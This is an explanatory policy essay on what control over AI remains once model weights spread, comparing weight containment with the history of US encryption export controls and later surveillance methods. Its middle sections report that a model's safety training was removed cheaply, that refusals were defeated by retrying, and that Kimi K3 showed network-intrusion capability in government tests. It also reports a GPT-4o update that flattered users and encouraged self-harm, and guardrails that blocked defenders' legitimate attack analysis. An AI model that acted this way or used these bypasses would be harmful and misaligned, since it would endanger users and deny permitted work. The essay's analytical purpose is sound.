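# Where control over AI goes if model weights cannot be contained

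## What is control over model weights, and how does it fail?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments and companies have tried to control the most capable models by controlling who has their weights, which works only while few people have them. Weights often spread further, because developers publish some strong models for anyone to download. Thieves could copy others, and rivals train their own models that are nearly as capable as the leading ones. Governments have already had to work out, when encryption software spread, what control remained and who exercised it.

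A model begins as an architecture, a long series of mathematical operations that engineers write in code. Its outputs are meaningless until it is trained. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights, of which a large model has billions or trillions, until the outputs become useful. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), US export control officials explained that the weights matter more than the other parts because architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas producing an advanced model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Anyone who obtains the weights can skip training and needs only enough hardware for inference.

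The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model only as a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay pointed out that open-weight is narrower than open source, since a company can release weights and still keep its training data and methods private. Weight-level containment, or containment for short, means controlling a model by preventing others from getting its weights.

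Several layers lie between a model and the person using it, and different firms often run them:

- chips, the specialised processors on which models train and run
- cloud providers, which rent out those chips in data centres
- inference endpoints, the online addresses (usually application programming interfaces, or APIs) to which users send requests for a running model
- repositories such as Hugging Face, from which people download weights
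- apps, and the stores that distribute them
- accounts, which tie use to a person, a company or a payment card

Every use of a closed model goes through an endpoint and an account. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights to their own machine, they no longer need the repository, but they do need chips for as long as they run the model.

### What ends when a copy gets out

A developer that hosts its own model has considerable control over how people use it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the main controls: the developer can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards and withdraw the model altogether. These controls still work on the developer's own service, but they don't apply to downloaded copies, so anyone who wants to avoid them can use a copy instead.

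*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI gave up the option of such a rollback when it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

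Some safeguards are easier to remove from a copied model than others. Filters and monitors are separate programs that run alongside a model, so whoever runs the copy can leave them out. Developers train refusals into the weights, so the copy retains them, but they are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Sometimes users can get past refusals without removing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

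Someone other than the developer may still be able to control how a copied model is used, though. A cloud company that serves the copy to paying customers can monitor, limit and ban them much as the developer could. If the person running the copy owns the hardware, no outsider can do this.

### Publication, theft and replication

Containment can fail in three ways. A developer can publish its weights, which is usually lawful and cannot be reversed. An intruder or employee can also steal or leak them. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated this as worse than chip smuggling, since a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in the world immediately, so a single loss is enough to end containment. Finally, a rival can train a model of similar ability. The original developer's weights remain contained, but that no longer keeps the ability from others. Distillation, which means training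 one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, is a cheaper way to get the same result.

Most restrictions bear on only one or two of these.

| Restriction | Publication | Theft or leak | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or licence for publishing weights | Stops developers within the law's reach | No effect | No effect |
| Security rules for developers and data centres | No effect | Main defence | Little effect |
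| Export licence for closed weights | No effect if published weights are exempt | Limits where lawful copies sit; a thief ignores it | Little effect |
| Export controls on chips | No direct effect | Thief still needs hardware | Slows it and raises the cost |
| Limits on who may query a model, and how often | No effect | No effect | Hinders distillation only |

Chip controls slow replication, but they may also make a rival more likely to publish the weights of the models it builds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a shortage of computing power makes open weights more attractive to Chinese developers, because a company that cannot serve every user itself can let other firms run the model in their data centres.

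### The export control that nobody enforced

The United States has tried once to put weights on its export control list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security created an entry for them, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Officials used the number of operations as a proxy for ability because models trained with more computing generally perform better. They chose 10^26 because the weights of less capable models were already stored on servers around the world. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but companies headquartered in 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could use an exception if they met security conditions. Officials would by default deny licences for destinations outside those 18. The entry also covered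 models trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

The control did not cover published weights or versions of them with a little further training (the allowance was at least 2 × 10^25 operations). The Bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones, and thought that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. A closed model needed no licence if its training took less computing than it would take to match the best published model, so each stronger open release would have automatically narrowed the control. The Bureau placed no new restrictions on API access, because it wanted to control where weights were stored while letting people abroad keep using the models.

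That left lawful transfers of closed weights by companies that, according to the Bureau, already held them closely. In practice, 4E091 would mostly have worked as a security standard for storing weights overseas.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the control on weights, but the Trump administration dropped the whole framework two days earlier, including a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, so the control was never tested. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials objected to the burden on companies and to the demotion of dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and the under secretary in charge told staff not to enforce the rule. Those objections concern the framework as a whole, so its abandonment is weak evidence about whether a control on weights could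 have worked.

The entry stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In May 2026, Congress's audit office found in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was not enforcing it. The Bureau formally removed 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, according to a law firm's client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule also required a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies could otherwise get round the limits on chip shipments by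 using the chips remotely in third countries.

### Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

Even at full strength, 4E091 would not have stopped Kimi K3, because its exemption for published weights would have covered the model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) records that Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter model as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. They came under a custom licence that lets other firms run the model on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Containment failed here by replication followed by publication. US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, saying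 it trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs, which Moonshot denies.

Four days before the weights came out, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model starts from a vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it completes. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average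 of 20.

The other part was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 step 17, and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times.

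K3 was clearly behind, but it could carry out an entire intrusion by itself, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The testers caution that the network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it, and that the model began with a foothold inside. One success in ten under those conditions shows a threat to small, badly defended systems. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited the testers to a few evaluations, so their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. A separate test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, similarly found that K3 sustained long attacks much more reliably than the open-weight models Irregular had evaluated before, but produced no verified solution on the hardest set of challenges.

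UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the US closed models to measure their maximum capabilities. The public versions run with those safeguards on, so an attacker choosing between a closed service and a downloaded K3 probably faces a smaller difference than the scores suggest. These safeguards can also hinder defenders. While responding to an intrusion in 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed US model to analyse the attack data, but the model's guardrails blocked the request as if it were hacking. Just Security reports that the company then did the work with GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

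The gap between open and closed models had been shrinking before K3. In November 2025 CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. AISI measures the gap as the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model with similar cyber ability. That gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched closed models from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

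On these figures, keeping a leading model's weights secret gives defenders roughly half a year before similar hacking ability is available without the safeguards. The estimate dates from July 2026, before K3's weights were released, and covers only cyber ability. It may not hold for the newest closed models. Two from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had measured, and the institute does not assume that open models will match those jumps after the same delay.

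### Where control might go

If containment lasts only months, most of a capability's life comes after it ends. The claim to test is that control then moves to other chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain that most users must pass through and where someone can watch, refuse or cut off use. It works best when there are few operators, the law can reach them, they can see what users are doing, the substitutes are poor, and users keep needing the service. A repository doesn't meet the last condition, because users no longer need it once they have downloaded the weights. A cloud provider does better because its customers need chips every day.

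A rival view is that control mostly lapses. Governments may well write new rules for clouds, app stores and accounts, but those rules would bind only people who would have behaved anyway, because anyone with a reason to avoid them could run a private copy. Another view is that the other chokepoints always mattered more than weights, so little is lost when the weights get out. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) leans towards this second view on cyber risk, much of which it attributes to how organisations deploy and contain models.

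The evidence so far fits more than one of these views. The November 2026 rule took weights off the control list and added a licence requirement for chips, which were already on it, when they go to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That looks like control moving from weights to chips. But Washington had been restricting chip exports since October 2022, more than two years before it listed any weights, which favours the view that chips were always more important to control. Moonshot's experience also favours that view. Within days of launching K3, it had to stop taking new subscribers because, although it had the weights, it had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted the model.

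A single attacker needs far less computing power than Moonshot did. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A chip shortage that holds back a company with a mass audience may therefore not stop someone who wants to break into one network. Control over mass-market use could move elsewhere while control over individual attacks lapses. K3's record of a few months is too short to settle whether this will happen, but encryption software has a record of decades.

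## Why did the United States give up its controls on encryption software?

An encryption program, like a set of model weights, is a file that anyone with a copy can run without the author's help. For about fifty years, the US government used export law to limit who could have strong encryption. People still copied the software out of the country, but the controls kept it out of most commercial products for years. The government gave up the controls in January 2000, mainly because US companies had convinced it that they were losing foreign customers because of the rules.

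Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the system is well designed, an eavesdropper has to try every possible key. Each extra bit of key length doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16 (about 65,000) times as much work to find as a 40-bit key. Encryption protects companies and private citizens from thieves, but it also hinders intelligence agencies and police with a warrant. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that most US interception targets other countries, not criminals, and that an intercept system has to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. Even weak encryption would disrupt this selection if enough people used it.

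### Licensing software as a munition

Cryptography was almost entirely a military subject until the 1970s. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM cipher with a 56-bit key, to protect its own sensitive but unclassified information, and businesses could use it too. IBM's earlier design had a 128-bit key. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), IBM reportedly shortened the key after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Around the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Internet commerce now depends on it.

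The NSA first tried to restrain encryption research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The university took legal advice, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment.

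Export law gave the government much more power. The State Department put virtually all encryption on the munitions list, whatever its purpose. To export it, a company needed an individual licence naming the product and the customer, and getting one could take weeks or months. The department took advice from the NSA and did not have to consider whether the customer could buy something equivalent elsewhere. Courts could not review its decision to list an item.

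No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but the export rules affected Americans too. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the weaker one. Companies therefore often sold the weaker version everywhere. The government could influence the security of software around the world by regulating a fairly small number of US companies.

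### The 40-bit limit and PGP

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two secret RSA algorithms could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month, so 40-bit keys were poor protection for data such as personnel records.

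About the same time, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann claimed he shared the code only with other Americans, but it quickly spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

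MIT Press also published PGP's source code as a printed book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book helped to end the case, since the government never challenged the implied claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered a printed program. Officials still restricted electronic copies. The State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's cryptography textbook but treated a disk with the same source code as a defence article.

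By the mid-1990s, licensing had failed to keep a popular program inside the country, but officials could tolerate that. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control* (Jarvis and Martin, 2024), several people from both sides of the dispute recall that PGP was too hard for most people to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. He said it would happily have let such developers write encryption if no company earning more than $10 million a year did so.

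### The Clipper chip

AT&T was already planning to sell strong encryption. In 1992 it announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. In a briefing for the White House, Sessions (1993), then director of the FBI, described a plan under which AT&T would fit 9,000 of the devices with a new NSA chip, Clipper, and the government would buy them for about $1,000 each. AT&T agreed and recalled the DES models.

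The Clinton administration announced Clipper in April 1993 as the centrepiece of key escrow, a scheme in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys so that the state can obtain them. Companies would get strong encryption that they could export freely, and police would still be able to listen in. It worked as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a permanent secret key, called the unit key. Two escrow agencies each held one part of the unit key, and neither part was any use alone.
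2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key. The chips used it to encrypt the call with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher.
3. The chips also exchanged a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), a short number that the receiving chip used to check that the field was valid. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared.
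4. Police who had intercepted a call could open the field with the family key and read the serial number. With legal authority, they could get both parts of the unit key from the escrow agencies, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

To stop people from leaving the field out, a chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid one. But it did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could check only the field's checksum, not whether the field really contained the session key. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found the flaw in 1994 while experimenting with a related encryption card that the NSA had supplied. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try made-up fields on a chip until one passed. The other telephone would then accept the call, with Skipjack at full strength,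 but the field would not help police decrypt it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had issued the standard, replied in June 1994 that the design still met its basic objective and that private use was voluntary. Criminals could therefore use something else, and most private buyers had little reason to choose a product that the government could decrypt. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw, because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves and Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt at almost no extra cost.

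AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on Clipper. The FBI bought about 9,000 of the telephone devices to get the market started, but few others bought them. Most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's note *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

In July 1996 the administration revised the scheme to let private companies hold the keys and began calling it key recovery. It then offered looser export rules to companies that agreed to cooperate. That November President Clinton took commercial encryption off the State Department's munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses.

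Moving encryption export licensing to the Commerce Department changed less than it seemed to. The licensing staff moved with the work, and the Justice Department gained a vote on export policy. Clinton's order also exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability, so officials could refuse a licence even if foreign companies already sold comparable products.

| Date | What companies could export fairly easily |
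|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit keys with approved algorithms |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys for two years, if the company promised to develop key recovery; keys of any length with key recovery |
| Late 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise; longer keys for certain users, such as insurers and subsidiaries of US companies |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length to non-government users, after a technical review; retail products to governments as well |

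In October 1996, eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty members. It is unclear how many meant to deliver it. In September 1997, RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. By the time 56-bit keys became freely exportable, customers wanted 128 bits. Vice President Al Gore announced in September 1999 that key length would largely cease to matter for export, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000.

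### What broke the controls

The courts threatened the controls but never definitively struck them down. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program online without a licence. A federal court in California held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and later found the licensing rules of both the State and Commerce Departments unconstitutional. In May 1999 an appeals court upheld the ruling against Commerce, two to one. The court objected that officials could delay a decision indefinitely and that no judge could review a refusal. That September it withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the new rules came out first and the rehearing never took place. Commerce then told Bernstein that the code could go online.

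Other judges disagreed. In 1996 a court in Washington dismissed a challenge by Phil Karn, the engineer who had asked to export the disk of Schneier's code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on a website, lost his case in 1998. An appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000 and held that source code is protected speech, but by then the controls had changed.

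Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who took part in the dispute. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, said that briefings to senior officials never treated the court cases as relevant to key escrow. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and said the rulings were the main reason key escrow ended. Their study covers only key escrow, which they think the administration gave up around late 1997, so it cannot show whether the May 1999 ruling influenced the wider retreat. Diffie and Landau write that the government feared a Supreme Court defeat and was delighted to have the Bernstein case declared moot. The litigation probably influenced the 2000 rules' lenient treatment of published source code more than it influenced the rest of those rules.

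Foreign competition mattered more. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. A later survey found 656 foreign products by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) updated that survey and counted 805 products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used ciphers stronger than DES. Industry had an interest in high numbers, and Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning for looser controls, partly funded the 1999 survey. The counts also don't measure sales.

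The government disputed the quality of foreign encryption products. Schneier (1999) complained in *International Cryptography* that officials had first denied that these products existed, then dismissed them as no good once surveys had found hundreds. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that US companies still dominated the world software market and that some foreign products were less secure than advertised. But it also found that customers could not judge the strength of encryption themselves and sometimes chose a foreign product because it looked stronger. Hoffman and colleagues cite Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had half the European market for internet banking.

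Such cases supported Microsoft, RSA and their trade associations, who argued throughout the decade that foreigners would get strong encryption anyway and that US companies would lose the business. The growth of online commerce made the issue more important. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, which made it harder to believe that foreigners would buy products with a US back door. Jarvis and Martin conclude that this fear of losing foreign markets ended key escrow. McConnell called industry the "strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, added a security argument that if foreigners were going to buy encryption, the government was better off if they bought an American product it knew about.

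This account rests on a few people's memories more than twenty years later, but it fits what happened in 1999. By then 258 members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the export rules, and industry supported it. Diffie and Landau argue that the administration changed the rules itself because a new law would have taken away its control over them. They add that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support to run for president. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and companies were unlikely to build strong encryption into their software if that meant they could not export it. Baker doubts that the lost sales would have been as large as industry claimed, but recalls that "nobody looked too closely" at the argument.

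PGP played a smaller part. It showed that the government could not contain a program, but the policy did not change until years after containment had failed. Open-source software, whose source code anyone may use and modify, was a wider problem. A US company could publish an operating system without encryption and programmers abroad could then add it, so the government had no single manufacturer to regulate.

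### What survived

The 2000 rules kept some of the export controls. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit most products for a technical review, and could generally start exporting 30 days later. They also had to report many of their sales. People who posted open-source encryption online had to notify the Bureau, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security. Exports to seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism remained banned.

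Many sales to foreign governments also still needed a licence unless the product counted as retail. Equipment for large networks, such as high-end routers, did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau note that national communications systems were the main target of US intelligence, so the licence requirement kept controls where the intelligence agencies most wanted them. The United States soon relaxed the rules further for its allies. After the European Union freed most of its own encryption trade in June 2000, US companies were allowed to export to 23 countries, including all 15 EU members, as soon as they had notified the Bureau.

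The Bureau refused only 9 of the 1,094 licence applications it processed in the 2000 fiscal year. It approved 842 and returned the rest without a decision. The review and reporting rules therefore probably did more to inform officials about products and buyers than to block sales. The Bureau admitted that controls were harder to enforce on open-source encryption than on commercial products. One company told it that a control on internet sales was unenforceable because the seller could not verify who the buyer was.

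### The case that delay was a success

Although they opposed the controls, Diffie and Landau conclude the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. Few civilians wanted encryption for much of that time, so the 1990s are a better test of the controls. Even in 2000, by their account, encryption protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications. The GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by civil liberties campaigners, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption. The government's own 1996 study said the controls may have discouraged US companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Public-key cryptography was invented more than twenty years before strong products based on it could be exported freely.

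The controls explain only part of that delay. Diffie and Landau also blame the difficulty of adding encryption to communications systems, since doing so costs a lot at the start and brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it. Few Americans used PGP, even though it was free and legal to use in the United States.

It is also unclear how much the delay helped the government. Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, later said that the bureau had not had much trouble with encryption in the 1990s. Police wiretaps also kept working after the controls were gone. Blaze reports that investigators met encryption in just 6 of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010 and that it never kept them from the evidence, partly because they could often get the unencrypted text from a computer. Those figures leave out foreign intelligence, where the delay probably helped most but agencies publish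 little. The harm is easier to see. Engineers designed the basic technologies of the web during the same years, and Blaze argues that the dispute distracted the cryptographers who could have helped make them secure.

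## Where did governments turn once strong encryption was everywhere?

As strong encryption spread, governments mostly turned to the companies that people still needed to send messages, store data or install apps. Where no company could or would help, police hacked phones and took over whole messaging services. Some of these methods lasted, but governments were already using the two methods with the widest reach, tapping phone lines and collecting call records, before the US export controls ended.

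The end of those controls in January 2000 made little difference to police at first, because few people encrypted anything. That changed when companies began to do it for their customers. In 2014 Apple started encrypting iPhones so that Apple itself could not unlock them, and in April 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption for its billion users. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that a message on such a service still passes through the provider's servers, but only the recipient's device has the key to unscramble it. A provider that receives a warrant therefore has no readable messages to hand over.

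### Phone companies and their records

In 1994, while the Clipper chip was failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because digital exchanges and mobile phones were making calls harder to tap. It required carriers to build networks that could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police with a court order, and Congress authorised $500 million towards the cost. A carrier does not have to decrypt a call unless it supplied the encryption and has the key. The act also exempts "information services", a category that came to include most messaging apps. Regulators extended CALEA to broadband providers and some internet phone services in 2005, but the FBI never persuaded Congress to add messaging apps.

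CALEA gave police access to the line but no way to read encrypted traffic on it. It also created a target for spies. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese state hackers had broken into American telecoms networks and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

Encryption hides less of the metadata than of the content. Metadata shows who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, and carriers need much of it to connect and bill calls. The US Supreme Court held in 1979 that police could record the numbers a person dialled without a warrant. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting Americans' call records in bulk. A federal privacy board reviewed the programme in 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.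 Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Police still obtain individual suspects' records, although since 2018 they have generally needed a warrant to get a week or more of phone location data.

A provider can also choose to keep very little data about its users. In 2016, a US grand jury demanded records from the makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but they could supply only the dates when a user had opened an account and last connected.

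### A weakened standard

The NSA also tried to weaken encryption itself. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so programs create them with random number generators. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Starting from a secret number s, the generator repeated two steps:

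1. It calculated the point sQ and output its x-coordinate, leaving off the first 16 bits.
2. It calculated the point sP and used its x-coordinate as the next secret number.

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points P and Q could know a number d for which P = dQ. That person could try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover sQ, then multiply it by d to get sP, which reveals the next secret number. With about 32 bytes of output, they could predict everything that followed, including keys. Nobody else could do this, because calculating d from P and Q alone is practically impossible.

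In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had lost the public fight over back doors in the 1990s and then pursued the same goal in secret. That month NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in one of its standards, and it later removed the generator from the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the encryption company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used toolkit. RSA denied that it had knowingly agreed to use a flawed generator. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output.

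Other attackers could exploit the same design by replacing the points. In 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, discovered that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders had swapped Q for a point of their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

### Hacking phones one at a time

Police can instead break into a particular phone. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not unlock an iPhone one of them had used. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger every iPhone owner. The Justice Department dropped the case in March, before any higher court had ruled, because an outside company had got into the phone. The department's inspector general later found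 that the FBI had not fully explored its own options before going to court.

James Comey, the FBI's director, said the tool worked only on a narrow range of iPhones. Police therefore need new tools as phones change, and a small industry sells them. Upturn, a research group, found that at least 2,000 US police agencies had bought equipment for extracting data from phones by 2020. Police must have the phone in hand to use this equipment, so it cannot replace a wiretap on someone who does not know they are under investigation. Spyware that infects phones remotely can be used on such a person, but it is expensive and few agencies have it.

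### Cloud backups and Britain's notices to Apple

The contents of a locked phone are often also stored elsewhere. Apple has the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and hands over the data under a valid warrant. In the San Bernardino case, it gave the FBI backups that ended about six weeks before the attack. Reuters reported that Apple had dropped a plan to offer end-to-end encryption for backups after the FBI objected. Apple did not offer it until December 2022, when it introduced Advanced Data Protection. Users have to turn this feature on, and it keeps the keys on their own devices.

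In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep or create the ability to help investigators. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports, from court documents, that the notice covered Apple users anywhere in the world and required Apple to remove encryption from their data where "reasonably practicable". Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain the next month.

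US officials objected to a British order that could expose Americans' data, and President Trump compared it to something China would do. Britain then replaced the order with a notice that covers only British users. A tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. Apple challenged the new notice in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*.

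For almost two years the British government would not say whether it had given Apple an encryption notice. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had done so and rejected the argument that confirming it would harm national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Martin writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the feature. The government said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help police.

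Britain has therefore kept access to most British users' backups without making Apple build anything new. It did not get the same control abroad, where users could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to the Apple support page cited in the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). British users can also avoid the notice by turning off iCloud backup and keeping an encrypted copy on a computer.

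### Taking over criminals' phone networks

Some companies sold phones with encrypted messaging, mainly to criminals, charging up to £1,500 for six months. Police could attack these services more easily than WhatsApp or Signal, because a small company ran the whole service and most of its customers were suspects.

EncroChat had about 60,000 users. French police got into its servers, which were in northern France, and from April 2020 used them to send malware to customers' phones. The malware copied messages before the phones encrypted them. EncroChat noticed in June and told its customers to throw their phones away. By June 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests and nearly €900 million in seized or frozen assets.

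Sky ECC was larger, with about 170,000 users. Belgian, French and Dutch police had broken its encryption by early 2021 and were following the messages of about 70,000 people. Belgian police arrested 48 people on the day of the first raids that March. In 2024 a Brussels court convicted more than 100 people in one trial that relied on messages from such phones.

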